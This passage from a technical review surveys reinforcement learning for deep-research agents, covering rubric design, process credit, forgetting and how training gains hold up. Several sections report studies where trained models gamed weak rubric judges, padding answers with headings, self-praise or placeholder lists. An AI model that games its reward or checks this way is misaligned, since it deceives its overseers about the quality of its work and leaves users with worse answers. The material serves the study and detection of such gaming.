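*QUEST* arranges its criteria in a tree. If a task asks for three museums that meet certain conditions, the tree could have one branch per museum. Each branch would end in leaves that a program can check, such as whether the museum opened before 1900 and whether the cited page confirms it. Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and each branch combines the scores below it. An agent that finds two of the three museums can earn partial credit, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero.

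Claude Sonnet 4.5 first browses the web and builds the tree, then turns it into a question. GPT-5 writes a Python script that scores the responses. Scoring one response takes about four minutes on average and sometimes 30, so the training code works on other rollouts in the meantime.

Open-ended reports were harder to score, and the team discarded two schemes. In the first, the judge read each report alone and marked every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. About half of the reports scored close to the maximum. The team suspects that a judge is too generous when it has nothing to compare a report with. In the second, the judge compared each report with one from a stronger teacher model and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. Early in training, the agent lost almost every time. Both schemes often give all the rollouts for a question the same reward, which provides no training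 signal for GRPO.

DR Tulu uses nearly the same three-level verdicts as the first scheme. Its pruning addresses the problem differently, by replacing criteria that every report meets.

In *QUEST*'s final scheme, the judge sees the agent's report next to a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives both a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion. If the weighted totals are $c$ for the agent and $r$ for the reference, the comparison score is $c/(c+r)$. The training code converts this into five reward levels:

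| Comparison score | Agent's total as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The narrow levels separate reports that a plain win-or-lose rule would treat as equal. But a report much better than the reference earns no more than one that just matches it, so an agent that regularly beats the reference stops learning from these tasks. *QUEST* doesn't compare a tree of criteria with a flat list, so it isn't clear how much the tree contributes.

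### Doing the research before writing the rubric

A rubric writer who sees only the question has to guess what a good report would contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting the evidence first. A model splits a topic into sub-questions and keeps those it can support with documents from local copies of Wikipedia and a library of scientific papers. Repeating this for up to three levels produces a tree of about 55 sub-questions. The model then writes both a research question and about seven rubric criteria from a handful of the most specific sub-questions. The rubric should therefore require only content that the question covers and the documents support.

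Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 9,000 such questions. After 750 GPU-hours of RL, the model averaged 68.3 on three long-form benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 9,700 GPU-hours. DR Tulu's final version, which was trained for longer, averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks. The two projects used different questions, judges and search tools in training, so better rubrics may explain only part of the difference in GPU-hours.

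A cleaner test kept the questions the same and changed only the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the average score was 67.1 with rubrics from the evidence tree, 64.8 with closed-book rubrics and 63.3 with search-based ones. DR Tulu had found search-based rubrics better than closed-book ones, but most of that advantage came from HealthBench, which Zhu and colleagues didn't use. On the three benchmarks that both teams used, the advantage shrinks to 0.5 points.

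The two experiments suggest that one quick search before writing a rubric does not reliably help. This may be because the first results for a broad question cover only part of it, so the criteria concentrate on that part. The evidence tree covers the topic more systematically, although it had an advantage in this test because the questions also came from the trees.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly. They took 750 reports and made a false copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as names and dates. A useful rubric should give the original a higher score. The evidence-tree rubrics did so for 93.9% of the pairs (missing 46), and search-based rubrics for 86.8% (missing 99). The reports came from the agent trained on evidence-tree rubrics, so they probably covered more of the facts that those rubrics check.

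In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a research agent investigate what a good answer to an existing question needs. The agent searched over several rounds and collected relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, and a model turned these into separate yes-or-no criteria. The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with rubrics from different authors.

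| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 69.9 | 39.4 |
| Existing expert-written benchmarks | 73.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 with research | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| Gemini with research | 71.7 | 41.5 |
| The model itself with research | 70.2 | 39.2 |

Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote after doing research were about as useful as those from experts, which matters because experts are expensive. The quality of the rubric's author made a clear difference. The table doesn't show how much the research helped, because it has no rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for the same questions without searching.

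GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 criteria of about five words each, while the expert-written ones averaged nine criteria of about 27 words. Short criteria are easier to judge correctly because long ones often contain several requirements.

### Crediting the step that found the evidence

A rubric score for the finished report doesn't show which searches helped. *Dr.Credit* also uses the rubric to score the research steps, and this process credit improved report-writing agents by 3.5 points.

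For each criterion, the judge keeps a list of the evidence the agent has already found. Opening a page earns the agent 0.5 for every criterion on which the page adds valuable new evidence and 0.2 for every criterion on which it adds a little, up to a total of 1. A page with valuable new evidence on one criterion and a little on two others earns 0.9. A second page with the same facts earns nothing. The search that led to a page also gets credit for it.

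The lists prevent an agent from earning credit repeatedly by opening pages that all repeat one fact. When the team scored each page without the lists, the average fell by 3.0 points, leaving it barely higher than with no process credit.

The full method also made the agent more efficient. With a limit of eight research steps, the agent scored 67.7 on the team's own validation questions. The agent trained without process credit scored 66.4 at best, with twelve steps. Training took 15% less time despite the extra judging, partly because the agent learned to finish its research sooner.

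### What a weak judge lets through

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

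At each checkpoint, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent new gains were errors by the judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

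The mistakes were of three kinds, and each accounted for roughly a third of the cases:

- The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. For example, it names a drug but not its main side effect, and the criterion asks for both.
- The answer never makes the required claim, but the judge infers it from the context.
- The answer is about the right topic but lacks the specific point. For example, it discusses a patient's outlook when the criterion asks for the five-year survival rate.

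GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Training didn't change the proportions either. A stronger judge therefore makes each kind of mistake less often but has the same weaknesses.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in the science run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit.

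### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Better judging doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

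The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on the criteria for being correct or leaving something out fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is a correlation, since the team didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

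A benchmark with rubrics can miss this problem. In the same run, the model's score on HealthBench rose until the end, even though judges without a rubric thought its answers had become worse. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight goes to whether an answer includes certain things. Most long-form benchmarks for research agents also use rubrics, so a higher score on them doesn't prove that people would prefer the reports. *QUEST*'s blind ranking by human annotators is better evidence of what people prefer.

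These models answered from memory. Their largest loss was in conciseness, which matters less in a report that is meant to be long. The loss of correctness is more worrying for research agents. An agent with sources can check its claims, but training encourages it to do so only if the reward penalises false ones.

### Can a builder predict which loopholes a model will find?

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge. In each run, Qwen3-4B received its ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if its answer had one feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific layout. The model was never told about the bonus.

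The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain this variation, the team looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor answer had it. An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature was equally common in both.

| Training questions | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began |
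|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Specific layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Healthcare | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Healthcare | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each set of questions, the model exploited the bonus earlier when the ratio was higher. Training reinforces everything in good answers, so if they often have the feature anyway, it becomes more common and the model soon collects the bonus regularly. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary score discouraged it at first, but it eventually did the most damage. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the 42.8 it had before training and the 47.4 it reached without a bonus.

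The order in which a model finds loopholes is partly predictable early in training, but this experiment doesn't show that it can be predicted before training starts. The method also requires the builder to know which feature to count, and identifying that feature takes most of the effort with a real judge.

Two checks before training seem informative. The first is to ask the untrained model to produce each feature on request, as Wang and colleagues did. Their model succeeded at least 95% of the time with three features but only 66% with the layout, which was also the only feature that spread slowly after exploitation began. The second is to test the judge on the untrained model's answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, compared with about 5% of each for GPT-OSS-120B. Of these two judges, the model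 heavily exploited only GPT-4o-mini. Neither check has much evidence behind it yet, since the first rests on one slow feature and the second on two judges, but both take little effort.

Comparing early answers with late ones during training helps show when a model starts to exploit its reward. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this from the training logs. It found the start of exploitation in all six runs, usually to within about 20 steps, while monitors that read one step at a time missed it in three of them.

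### Which remedies work?

Using a stronger judge has the largest measured effect on gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues compared ratings of overall answer quality, made without a rubric, from before and after training. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Quality still fell with the stronger judge, which is a reason to change the rubric as well.

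Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All rollouts for a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well whichever criteria remain.

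The table shows Claude's scores on the two benchmarks. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, when exploitation was well advanced.

| Model and subject | Peak without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
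| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in almost every case, by up to 7 points, and needed no extra calls to the judge. But it only slowed the decline. With 50% dropout, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In all six rows, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

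Dropping similar criteria together works better than dropping each one independently. If two criteria both ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a trick that exploits them still earns reward in three steps out of four. Dropping them as one block removes both 50% of the time. This further improved scores late in training, in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

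Yang and colleagues also tested a method that concentrates the reward on fewer criteria by giving more weight to those on which the rollouts differ most. Its score in medicine late in training was 27.0, lower than with no remedy. DR Tulu's pruning also favours such criteria. DR Tulu may avoid the problem because it keeps adding new criteria and never drops the first set, but nobody has tested the pruning rule separately.

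A builder could stop training at the peak, since every later checkpoint is worse. The training judge's score keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to find the peak. Grading a sample of answers with a stronger model every 20 steps does work, and it costs far less than using that model to grade every rollout.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

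Negative criteria are the most obvious fix for rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, but no one has yet measured their effect. DR Tulu uses them without testing them separately, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest them as future work. A negative criterion can also only penalize a fault that someone has noticed. DR Tulu writes its negative criteria from the agent's latest rollouts, which is promising because new tricks appear there first.

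Repairing a rubric before training has a small measured benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5.1 checked every question and its criteria for missing evidence, overlap and mismatches, and changed 91.5% of the pairs it kept. Without these repairs, the average benchmark score after 75 training steps was 65.6 instead of 67.1. When the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.2 did the repairs, the average was 67.0. The team measured benchmark scores but not exploitation of the rubrics, so the repairs may have made the rubrics more useful without making them harder to game.

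Rewriting rubrics can also make matters worse if the model being trained does it. Mei and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model repeatedly write new rubrics and train on them. Its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. Each round's rubrics came from a model that the previous round had already distorted. Qwen3-8B wrote DR Tulu's rubrics without causing such a collapse, but that copy of the model was not trained along with the agent.

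A warning sign appeared one round earlier. The share of rewards at or very near 0 or 1 was 10% in the first round and 5% in the second, then jumped to 20% in the third. Mei and colleagues suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. The rule would have worked on both models they tested, which have 14 and 30 billion parameters, but it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose the threshold.

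## Which gains last after further training, repeated runs and changes of system?

A real gain in an agent's performance may not last. The agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Later training may overwrite what it learned, or it may work less well in a new harness. A newer general model may do the same job without special training.

### New abilities or better odds?

RL reinforces attempts the model already makes at least occasionally, so it may only make rare successes common. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If RL taught new abilities, the model should solve problems after RL that it couldn't solve before, even in hundreds of attempts.

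On the training problems, RL raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) kept falling as training went on. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still had a higher pass@$k$ at large $k$. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model left the single-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

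Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its single-attempt score is 5%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 70% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its single-attempt score rises to 42%, but its pass@256 falls to 60%. In this example, training made the model's usual methods more common, and the unusual methods needed for the other 40 problems became too rare to appear.

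The loss at large $k$ may not matter to users, since nobody reads 256 reports to find the good one. It matters more to builders, because if RL only makes the base model more likely to produce what it already could, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and money may be better spent on a stronger one.

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Three RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their untrained versions for up to 16 attempts, while the gap narrowed for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But 16 attempts is far fewer than 256, and the untrained models might have caught up with more attempts.

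### The same test on search agents

A search agent can use what it learns from one result in its next query, and repeated guessing can't replace that. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can therefore expand what such an agent is able to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Each version then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

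Comparison questions need two separate searches, such as one for each of two films. Bridge questions need searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. The mathematics problems served as a control, with no search tool and no mathematics in training. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once.

| Questions | Untrained | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
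|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do when its searches depend on each other, but the evidence is thin. If RL had no effect and each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In the control, the SFT version solved five more mathematics problems than the untrained model despite not being trained on any, which also shows how much these counts vary.

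The contrast between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL version solved nine bridge questions that the SFT version never solved, and the reverse was true of only one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But this was a weak form of SFT, because it used only 200 sessions, which the team constructed from HotpotQA's notes on which passages support each answer, so the model had no strong agent's reasoning to learn from.

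Guessing also raises pass@64 scores. An agent asked which of two films came out first will be right half the time without any research, so 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. Bridge questions are a better test because their answers are harder to guess.

The untrained and RL versions performed about the same on single attempts and differed only over many attempts, so RL made little difference here for someone who runs the agent once. Yue and colleagues found the reverse.

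### Why long sessions blur the distinction

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found RL ahead as the number of attempts grew, on programming, tool calls, database queries and a grid game. They attribute this to RL making long sequences of ordinary actions more likely. On command-line tasks, the untrained model gave the RL model's individual actions largely the same range of probabilities as its own actions, but the two models' probabilities for a whole successful session differed enormously.

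Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task in 0.08% of attempts, so even 64 attempts include a success only about 5% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, single attempts succeed 12% of the time and 64 attempts almost always include a success. By the pass@64 test, the model has gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. For research agents that make dozens of searches, whether training appears to add new abilities therefore depends partly on the length of the task.

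The actual improvement was less uniform than in this example. Zhu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B in the same situations before and after GRPO and scored its next action by the exact value of the move in the grid game and by the share of tests passed in programming. After GRPO, the model chose a better action than before in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in programming.

The result changed when the team inserted a mistake just before the model's turn. The RL model then chose better 65.7% of the time in the game and 67.3% in programming. It also completed more tasks from those positions, with 51.3% against 38.6% in the game and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that RL teaches agents to recover from their own errors. None of these tasks involves web research, where an agent often gets no clear sign that it has made a mistake.

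### Success in every run

All four studies count a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. A user who can't recognise a good answer needs the agent to succeed every time, and its chance of doing so can fall even as its average success rate rises. If an agent always solves half its questions and never solves the rest, its chance of succeeding in all four of four runs on a randomly chosen question is 50%. If training changes it so that it solves each question 70% of the time, its average success rate rises by 20 points, but its chance of four successes falls to 24%.

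The results from Yue and colleagues suggest that RL usually moves the model in the better direction, at least on its training problems. The single-attempt score equals the share of problems the model ever solves multiplied by its average success rate on those problems. Pass@256, which approximates that share, fell, while the single-attempt score rose by a factor of 1.63. The average success rate on solvable problems must therefore have risen by roughly that factor or more.

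GRPO's design also favours consistency. When the model solves a question 90% of the time, a group of eight rollouts still includes at least one failure 57% of the time, so training continues to push the model towards solving it every time. This argument applies only to questions that are similar to those in training and have answers that are either right or wrong.

Measuring consistency directly would take little extra work. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

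$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Zhai and colleagues could calculate this from the 64 attempts per question they already have for the untrained, SFT and RL versions of one search agent. For long reports, a team would first have to decide what counts as success, such as reaching the same main conclusions with adequate sources.

### Why training on a model's own outputs may do less damage

Training a model to do research is rarely the last change to its weights. A company may later train the same model to handle customer service or follow instructions more closely, and models often lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call forgetting.

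RL may cause less forgetting because it starts from what the model already writes. The 2025 paper *RL's Razor* gave this idea its name: of all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model. The underlying mathematics is short. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $p$ its success rate on the new task. Among all policies that always succeed, the closest to $\pi_0$ keeps the model's own successful attempts in their original proportions and drops the failures. Call it $\pi^*$. Its distance from the original, measured as KL divergence, is

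$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

A model that already succeeds one time in four has to move only $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Now suppose that SFT makes the model copy a teacher $q$ whose sessions all succeed. The distance becomes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log \frac{1}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The last term measures how much the teacher's successful sessions differ from the model's own. It is never negative, so copying a teacher exactly moves the model at least as far as the shortest route would, and usually much further.

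These are ideal end points, and a real RL run won't reach $\pi^*$ exactly. Distance on the new task also only roughly predicts the damage on other tasks. Still, the formula suggests that whose sessions the model trains on matters more than whether the method is SFT or RL. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, as Iris's developers do between rounds of RL, should also do fairly little damage.

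### Four skills in sequence

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages and tested every skill after each one. It used RL alone for mathematics and instruction following, and SFT followed by RL for search and for customer service in an online shop.

| Latest stage | Competition mathematics | Multi-hop search | Online shop | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
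| None | 6.5 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.8 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training for the online shop cut the search score from 37.4 to 9.4, below the untrained model's score. The next stage raised it to 25.0 without any search training. Much of the search skill had therefore survived, but the model had stopped using it properly. Similarly, the Sokoban models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new instructions.

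Wang and colleagues also measured the effects of SFT and RL separately. They took solutions the model wrote after its mathematics stage and checked how often later versions still ranked the same next token first. Where the original model had been confident, the top-ranked token almost always stayed the same. In competition mathematics, it had been unsure about roughly 5% of tokens. Agreement on those tokens fell to 73.8% after SFT for search and stayed there after RL. It then fell to 67.2% after SFT for the shop, and the two remaining rounds of RL lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

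SFT therefore caused nearly all the change after the mathematics stage. But this test used mathematics text rather than search sessions, and RL for search was unlikely to change how the model writes mathematics. Wang and colleagues also don't report a search score measured between the shop's SFT and RL stages, which would show directly when the search skill collapsed.

By contrast, Xi and colleagues used only RL. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.1 on search questions after training on them, and between 42.9 and 46.2 after further training in one of four other environments. Across all 20 pairs of environments, the average loss of the earlier skill was about 2 points and the largest about 9. The two studies used different base models and tasks, and customer service with up to 15 tools may interfere more with search than a household game does. Even so, the results are consistent with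 SFT causing most of the forgetting.

### Getting lost skills back

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the model from the end of the fourth stage. They trained a separate expert for each task from the same base model, then fine-tuned the four-stage model on the experts' best sessions. This method is called self-distillation, although the sessions didn't come from the four-stage model itself.

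In on-policy distillation, the model trains on sessions it generates itself. A teacher, the version saved after the relevant stage, assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. When a simple version of this method was used on search, the teacher gave very low probabilities to tokens that end an answer, so the model stopped finishing its answers and its test score fell to zero. The working version adds a second term to the training objective at points where the teacher's probability is spread over many tokens, so that the model can still produce several reasonable continuations.

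The combined method, called a mixture of low-rank experts, starts from the self-distilled model and freezes its weights. It then uses RL to train a small set of added weights for each task, and the agent loads the set that fits its current environment.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Multi-hop search | Online shop | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, no repair | 10.2 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
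| Self-distillation | 22.3 | 38.0 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.3 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Averaging the four stages' weights | 14.8 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Combined method | 21.0 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| A separate expert for each task | 25.8 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Self-distillation fully restored search but cut instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6. Too little instruction-following data can't explain this loss, because about 226,000 of the 559,000 training sessions came from the instruction-following expert. Training on that expert's good answers somehow failed to reproduce its skill. RL did much better. The combined method applies it to this same damaged model and raises instruction following to 85.0.

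On-policy distillation recovered over half of the lost search skill and kept instruction following almost intact. SFT typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as RL or on-policy distillation did. However, self-distillation ran for 1,000 steps and on-policy distillation for 100, so part of the difference between them may come from the amount of training.

The combined method has the best overall results because it keeps each skill in a separate set of weights, so training on a later task can't overwrite an earlier skill. However, the agent must then choose the right set to load. A request for a report in a strict format needs search and instruction following in the same session, and Wang and colleagues haven't tested such mixed tasks. They also used only one base model and one main order of stages. After fine-tuning an existing research agent for another task, it is safest to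 retest its searches, since the new task's score won't show whether they have got worse.

### New tools and fewer turns

A trained agent's harness also changes over time. Shao and colleagues found that DR Tulu worked well with a different page-reading service in testing, even though the form of the text also changed. The harness truncated long pages in training, while Qwen3-8B summarised them in the tests. This was a fairly easy change, because a summary can include material from the part of a page that truncation would remove.

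DR Tulu improved during training even though one of its tools always failed, but this result is harder to interpret. The agent has three tools, so it can learn to rely on the other two. A tool that always fails is also easier to learn about than one that fails occasionally or returns an outdated page without warning. An agent that has learned to avoid a broken tool might keep avoiding it after someone repairs it.

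A lower turn limit can remove the benefit of RL. When Zhu and colleagues gave both versions of their agents fewer turns, the RL model's lead shrank and on some tasks reversed, even where the limit still left plenty of room for better scores. This would make sense if RL mainly helps agents recover from errors, because recovery takes extra turns. A team that lowers an agent's turn limit to save money may lose much of the gain from RL training.

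Zhu and colleagues propose varying the turn limit during training, which in their tests improved scores across different limits and reduced the decline in single actions. Exact scores for each step also helped in the grid game. On tool-calling tasks, which have no exact scores and are closer to what research agents do, two methods with more detailed feedback did about as well as GRPO.

Skills that depend on the harness's rules seem more fragile than searching and reading. DR Tulu 2 carried its searching and reading skills over from local search to the live web. The agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to abstain never explicitly abstained in another team's harness. Changes to context management could matter just as much, because it strongly affects scores on long searches.

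### When a newer model arrives

Specialised training may also lose its value as general models improve. OpenAI released its specialised deep research agent in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. On the four long-form benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used, GPT-5 with a search tool averages 65.8 and the specialised agent 64.9. GPT-5 scores higher on healthcare and general reports but lower on the two scientific benchmarks. Some of these scores come from leaderboards or samples of 100 questions, so the averages are best read as a tie, with the general model catching up in about six months.

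Google's models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro with search scores higher than Gemini Deep Research on ResearchQA (74.3 vs. 68.5) but lower on DeepResearch Bench (46.3 vs. 48.8). Shao and colleagues conclude that the underlying model matters a great deal in addition to the research pipeline.

Among open models, specialised training can still make up for a large difference in size. DR-Tulu2-4B averages 49.3 on ten benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues report is within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model from the same family with nearly 100 times as many parameters. According to Ai2, DR-Tulu2-4B also beats an agent built on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by more than 8 points. However, a team that can afford to run the larger Qwen model can get about the same average without the specialised training.

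The best commercial models are far ahead on the hardest searches. DR-Tulu2-4B scores 44.6% on BrowseComp, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 85%. Their harnesses differ, but that alone can't explain a 40-point gap. The commercial models are general-purpose, but their developers probably trained them to search as well. If so, research training is still valuable, and the large developers now include it in their main models.

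For smaller teams, the arrival of better general models limits how long a trained agent has to pay for itself. If a better model arrives after six months, DR Tulu would have to handle about 180 queries a day to reach its break-even point of about 33,000 queries, or 790 a day if the $200,000 in salaries is included.

An agent's training questions, rubrics and local search environments can be reused when its base model is replaced, although questions that the new model can already answer easily will teach it little. Developers still have to pay for another RL run. For DR Tulu 2, Ai2 and its partners started again from a newer base model with half as many parameters as the first DR Tulu. *QUEST* applied one recipe to two generations of Qwen models.

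### Comparisons that are still missing

Only the experiment by Zhai and colleagues compares a prompted model, SFT and RL on the same test of repeated runs. Its prompted model had simple search instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a well-designed workflow would perform.

The missing experiment on further training would teach research skills to one copy of a base model by SFT alone and to another by RL alone, then train both on the same unrelated task and measure how much of those skills each keeps. Prompted workflows add no training that could be lost, but if a provider updates the underlying model, prompts tuned for the old version may no longer help.

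No study discussed here tests all three kinds of agent with the same new tools or a lower turn limit, and none repeats prompt optimisation, SFT and RL separately on successive base models to see which gain shrinks fastest. Testing the agents with new tools or turn limits would take less compute, because it needs no new training once the three agents exist.
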